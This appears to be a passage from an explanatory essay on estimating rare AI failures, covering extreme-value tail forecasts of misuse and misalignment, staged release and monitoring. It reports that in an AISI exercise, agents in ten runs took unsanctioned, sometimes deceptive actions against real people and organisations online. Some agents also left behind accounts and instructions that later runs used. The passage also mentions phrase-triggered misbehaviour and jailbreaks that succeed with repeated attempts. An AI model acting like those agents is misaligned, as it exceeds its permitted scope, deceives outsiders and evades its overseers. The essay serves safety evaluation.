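The score rises with p and spreads out the extremes of the scale so that a straight line can describe the upper tail. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory implies that the tail has one of three shapes. In one of these, the Gumbel shape, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample.

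Finally they extend the line. In a deployment with n queries, the riskiest query should have about the score that a share 1/n of all queries exceeds. If the line is ln(share) = a × score + b, with a negative, then

> score of the riskiest query = −(ln n + b) / a

and reversing the conversion turns this back into a probability. It follows that −ln p falls as a power of n. An invented example shows the effect, with a tail in which every tenfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros:

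| Riskiest query in | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failure. Yet the forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one that produces the failure one time in ten.

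Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. For misuse, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For misaligned behaviour, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that adapt a model to an application, and measured how often the model chose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of a line to the riskiest ten. The table converts their average logarithmic errors into factors, so a factor of 10 means that a forecast was ten times too high or too low:

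| Forecast | Tail method | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest misuse query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of misuse queries above a danger threshold, from 1,000 test queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 320 |
| Probability of a misaligned choice under the riskiest system prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The tail method was better every time, but its typical error, a factor of 50, is large. A minority of very poor forecasts accounts for much of this error, since 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest misuse query were within a factor of 10. When 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000, that share was 86%. Underestimating the risk can lead a developer to release an unsafe model, and the tail method did so in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

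Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, but an attacker would accept any correct wording. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telling keyword. Predictions for the riskiest query were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. This suggests that the method also works for the more realistic measure, although sampling so many answers takes a lot of compute.

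The largest deployments in these experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test sets. A widely used model receives billions of queries a day, at least a million times as many as a test set of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but they have no data there, and ten points from one sample are weak evidence for such a long extrapolation. They acknowledge that a test set may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line holds.

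Jones and colleagues extend work by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, who in 2024 estimated the probability that a model would produce one specific token in response to artificial prompts. John Hughes and colleagues found a similar pattern that year, in which the share of harmful requests that get past a model's safeguards grows predictably with the number of attempts. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage, which would combine tail forecasts with the replay of real conversations. Replay supplies realistic queries, and tail forecasts might cover behaviour too rare for replay to measure.

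### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Some of these actions involved deception. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and they were apparently trying to complete their assigned task. AISI found no resulting harm.

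If the runs were independent, ten in 122 would put the true rate between roughly 4% and 15%. They weren't independent, because agents in some runs left behind accounts and instructions that agents in later runs found and used. The average also conceals a difference between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 |
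| Five others | 44 | 0 |

By the rule of three, 44 clean runs are compatible with a rate of almost 7%, even if the other five models all behaved alike. So the exercise doesn't show that those models are safe in this setting.

A rarer behaviour, with a one in 10,000 chance of occurring per run, would have had about a 99% chance (0.9999^122) of not appearing in any of the 122 runs. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 30,000 runs, and each run is a long task in a simulated network.

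For Mythos 5, though, the behaviour was common under these conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its intended scope. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. A larger sample of ordinary conversations would not have helped much to predict the behaviour, because they lacked the conditions that produced it. AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

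### What no extrapolation covers

Tail forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries. Some of the models trained on insecure code misbehaved only when a prompt contained a certain phrase. If no test query contains such a phrase, the ten highest scores come from other queries, and the line fitted to them cannot predict the misbehaviour that the phrase triggers. As with the missing floods, a larger sample from the same distribution would not help.

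Users who adapt cause a different problem, because they change how often a dangerous query occurs. Suppose one query in ten million gets past a model's safeguards half the time. Ten million random queries should then produce an average of about 0.5 failures. But if the person who finds the query posts it online and 10,000 people try it, the expected number of failures rises to about 5,000. The model hasn't changed, and the forecast was right for the original distribution of queries. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adjust their queries to the model's answers.

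Developers can instead search for failures directly, by optimising prompts or by training a model to misbehave. This doesn't depend on a random sample of users, so it can find failures outside past usage. But it doesn't reveal how often they would occur. A search may find failures too rare to matter, or miss common ones because it was poorly directed. It works best alongside forecasts, which can help direct it. When Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks, they made the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the difference in risk was more than a hundredfold, they were right 79% of the time.

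### Release in stages and monitoring in use

Since testing can't reveal the rarest failures, a developer can release a system to a few users first and expand only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose each stage has ten times as many uses as the one before. After n uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, so the next 10n uses should produce at most about 30 failures, even if nobody notices any until the stage ends. Going straight from 1,000 tests to ten million uses could produce as many as 30,000 failures. Adding stages of 10,000, 100,000 and one million uses, at two weeks each, would delay full release by six weeks.

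This works only if early users resemble later ones. Waymo's published miles all come from five areas, and San Antonio, where the car ended up in the creek, is not one of them. Floods also stranded cars in Austin, which is one of the five, so even many miles in an area may not cover its rare weather. The first users of a language model may also be enthusiasts or trusted companies, who have less reason to misuse it than some later users.

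The people affected in the early stages of deployment also bear the risk of failures that testing missed. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, treat this as a trade between smaller risks now and larger gains later, as the cars improve through use. The argument is strong for driverless cars that are already about as safe as people, because every year of delay leaves more of the driving to humans, and a single crash harms a limited number of people. It is much weaker where one failure could be catastrophic. It is also weaker where deployment can't be reversed. Waymo could restrict its fleet on the day of the flood, but a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its parameters.

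Monitoring can reveal changes in use that no test anticipated. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability among incoming queries and updating the forecast as it rises, which makes the method less vulnerable to distribution shift. But rarity also makes detection difficult, as Liu and Feng note in comparing dangerous traffic events to rare diseases. Suppose a model handles ten million conversations a day, 1,000 of them harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 990 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Checking each alarm for one minute takes about 1,700 hours a day and requires reviewers to read many innocent users' conversations.

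Alarms can also come too late, or too many can come at once. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovery, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. General security monitoring detected the behaviour through unusual network traffic, and AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. In the San Francisco power cut, human backup failed because all the cars needed it at the same time.

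When monitoring finds a fault, the developer needs evidence from the repaired system that the repair works. If a car wrongly passed one stopped school bus in 1,000 before the repair, the developer would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show that the new rate is lower. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 after its cars had illegally passed school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the American road safety regulator later opened an inquiry into the repair, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.
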